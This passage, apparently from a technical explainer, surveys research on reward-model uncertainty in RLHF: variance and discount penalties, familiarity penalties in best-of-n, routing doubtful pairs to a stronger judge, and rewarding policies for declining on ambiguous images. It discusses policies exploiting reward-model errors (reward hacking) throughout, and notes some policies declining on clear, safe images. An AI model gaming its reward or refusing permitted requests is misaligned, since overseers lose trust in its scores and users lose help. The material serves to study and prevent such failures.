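| Average − variance / (2β), with β = 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.79 | A |

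The result depends on the size of the penalty, and a developer has to choose it. Hahami and colleagues derive the variance rule from a more general formula:

adjusted score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each ensemble member's score. The formula gives the average score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. When the scores follow a bell curve, it gives exactly the variance rule. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. They acknowledge that the two penalties do different jobs and need not be equal.

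The variance rule can give far too low a score when the members' scores fall into separate clusters. Suppose eight of ten members score a response 3 and the other two score it −1, for an average of 2.2. With β = 0.25, the general formula gives −0.6, but the variance rule gives −3.5, far below the lowest score. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains better policies.

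Another option is to divide by the doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes:

discounted value = average / (1 + λ × (α × model disagreement + β × annotator disagreement))

The three constants set how much each kind of doubt counts (this β is unrelated to the earlier one). If model disagreement is the only doubt counted and the constants are 1, response A above gets 1.67 and response B gets 1.37, so A again scores higher.

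However, dividing is risky with preference scores. A response with a score of −2 and a spread of 1 would get −1, so uncertainty would raise its score. Adding 100 to every score, which leaves the Bradley-Terry model's preference probabilities unchanged, would also change how much the discount matters.

Singha tested the method on small grid worlds and simulated robots, with three artificial annotators. The main result is 93.6% fewer visits to "trap" squares, which offer a misleading reward. These tests are weak evidence for language models. The paper also gives two very different visit counts for the discounting agent on the same ten-by-ten grid, 10 and 274. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies a related idea to language models by giving uncertain rewards less weight during training, and reports less exploitation of the reward model's errors.

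### Penalize unfamiliar responses

A more informative test comes from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal state on a policy's ordinary answers to grade-school mathematics problems, which required no labels. They then used its error as a penalty in best-of-n:

adjusted score = reward score − λ × prediction error

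An answer key determined whether the selected response was right. In each cell, the first figure is the best accuracy at any n and the second is the accuracy at n = 512:

| Task | Reward score alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
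| BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward score and picking the most familiar response worked best. On BigBench-Hard, choosing among 512 candidates by reward score alone cut accuracy to a tenth of its peak.

These results cover one small policy and mainly one reward model, and part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required final line. On a task where wrong answers have the usual format, the penalty would have less to detect. It would also penalize a correct but original proof.

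A larger network copied the internal state with about half the error of a simpler one, but accuracy at n = 512 was 80.2% with the larger network and 82.2% with the simpler one. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger network had also become good at reproducing unusual responses, so its error no longer distinguished them from ordinary ones. A developer should therefore choose the estimator by how well it finds scoring errors rather than by how accurately it copies the internal state.

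### Send doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also replace a doubtful score rather than lower it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 human preference pairs. The model compares two responses directly and estimates how far the pair is from the training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

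The researchers based the threshold on distance alone, not on how close the two responses were, because a stronger judge would add little where people simply disagree. They tested the system on *RM-Bench*, which includes pairs where style favours the wrong answer:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, style favours wrong answer | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 44.9% | 518 seconds |
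| Most uncertain 10.7% | 71.6% | 49.2% | 1,113 seconds |
| Most uncertain 26.7% | 76.6% | 56.9% | 2,200 seconds |
| Most uncertain 44.1% | 81.9% | 65.3% | 3,007 seconds |
| Random 44.1% | 77.1% | 59.1% | 2,615 seconds |
| All | 88.1% | 78.9% | 5,642 seconds |

Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs to the judge gave 69% of the improvement the judge could provide, in 53% of the time. A random selection of the same size gave 45% of the improvement. The uncertain pairs took the judge longer, which suggests they really were harder.

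On pairs where style favours the wrong answer, accuracy was still 13.6 points below the judge's. The reward model had therefore made many mistakes on pairs it treated as familiar, which the router never sent to the judge.

The benefit for a trained policy was small. When the judge handled up to 18.3% of comparisons during reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% without a judge and 28.5% with random routing.

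Xu and colleagues assume that the judge is reliable, and on *RM-Bench* it was much better than the reward model. But on cases that no available annotator can settle, the judge may be extrapolating too, so a developer should test it on hard pairs with reference labels before letting it override the reward model. Xu and colleagues also suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people, whose labels could help fill the coverage gap.

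### Rewarding a policy for admitting doubt

A policy can also learn to decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient, if the reward model scores that response correctly. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) studied this with models that answer questions about images. One image shows a drone with a wired module that could be a hobbyist's sensor or part of a weapon. The policy describes the image, judges whether the description supports a confident answer, and then responds.

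The researchers compared two reward models. The outcome version learned from a label on the final response only, while the process version also had labels for the description and the judgement. They used each to train two policies, and another model, GPT-5.4, graded the results with two different scoring guides:

| Policy and training | Declines because the image is ambiguous, first guide | The same, second guide | Declines on clear, safe images |
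|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, before training | 58.97% | 12.1% | 0.17% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, outcome reward | 55.42% | 28.5% | 1.25% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, process reward | 63.59% | 38.8% | 1.76% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, before training | 48.66% | 21.8% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, outcome reward | 48.34% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, process reward | 61.55% | 91.1% | 4.84% |

The first column is the paper's measure of accuracy on ambiguous images. Training Gemma on the outcome reward lowered it from 58.97% to 55.42%, while training on the process reward raised it to 63.59%.

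The experiment compares two ways of placing labels. It does not test training on confident cases alone, because both reward models learned from the same 3,000 reasoning traces written by language models, and half of those traces concerned ambiguous images.

The drop is also uncertain, because it amounts to about 33 of 931 questions in a single training run, and under the second guide the outcome reward increased how often Gemma declined. There is better evidence for the process reward, which did best on ambiguous images for both policies and under both guides. That result supports labelling whether the stated confidence fits the evidence, separately from the final answer. On ambiguous cases, annotators may be able to give that label even when they can't say which answer is right.

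### Errors that every member shares

All the methods that rely on disagreement can miss errors, because reward models can agree on a wrong score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but didn't eliminate it, because all members shared some error patterns. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalized better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model.

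*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why averaging the scores of several reward models helps. If a reward model's scores are close to the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, the gains from optimizing it carry over to true quality. Averaging brings the scores closer to the true reward by cancelling errors that differ between the models, but it doesn't remove errors they share.

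How much remains depends on the correlation between members' errors. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of members:

effective members = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

J is the actual number of members and ρ is their average correlation. With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The figure stays below 2 however many members of the same kind are added.

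The scores alone also can't reveal the error that all the members share. Suppose all five members give a polished proof a 3. The proof may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 0 and all five overrate it by 3 points. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. They also mention an earlier study of language reward models in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error.

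Training only on confident labels makes ensemble members more likely to share errors, because the data they all learn from fit both the correct rule and the looks-correct rule. Building the members from different language models may help, as the differences between the Llama and Gemma reward models suggest. But catching an error they all make still requires reference labels.

### When to stop, ask a person or retrain

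The rule below for managing a training run is a judgement based on the results of these studies, none of which provides a complete rule. Its numbers are starting points.

The first step is to sort the hard pairs that have reference labels by the uncertainty estimate. The threshold is then set at the highest uncertainty level below which the reward model picks the better answer at least 90% of the time, and confirmed on other pairs. If no such level exists, the estimate doesn't track the reward model's errors, and every hard case should count as doubtful.

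Experts should then check the policy each time its KL divergence doubles. On 200 hard prompts, they compare an output from the new policy with one from the last policy that passed, without knowing which is which. If the two policies were equally good, the new one would win 113 or more comparisons only 4% of the time. At the earlier price of $33 per answer, the 200 comparisons cost $6,600. The experts should also judge 100 random pairs of new outputs that fall below the threshold, because disagreement can't reveal shared errors.

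| What the check shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| The new policy wins at least 113 of 200 comparisons | Accept it and continue |
| The reward score has risen, but the new policy wins fewer than 113 | Stop and return to the last accepted policy |
| A single case is above the threshold, and a mistake would be costly | Send it to a person who can judge it, or to a stronger judge that has passed the same test |
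| The share of outputs above the threshold has doubled since training began | Pause, label a random sample of current outputs and retrain the reward model |
| The reward model is wrong on 16 or more of the 100 pairs below the threshold | Pause and retrain in the same way, then set a new threshold |

The last limit allows for chance. If the error rate were still 10%, 16 or more errors in 100 would occur only 4% of the time.

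The stopping test is strict. A new policy whose true win rate is 55% would pass only 36% of the time, so some runs will end too early. The developer then misses some improvement but keeps a policy that experts preferred. A team that can collect more comparisons can detect smaller gains.

The same comparison can determine n for best-of-n. One can start with a small n and keep doubling it as long as experts prefer the outputs the larger n selects. The right n may be 64 for ordinary requests and 1 for hard code reviews, so each row of the audit table needs its own limit. Prompts on which even the experts can't tell good outputs from bad should stay out of reward training.
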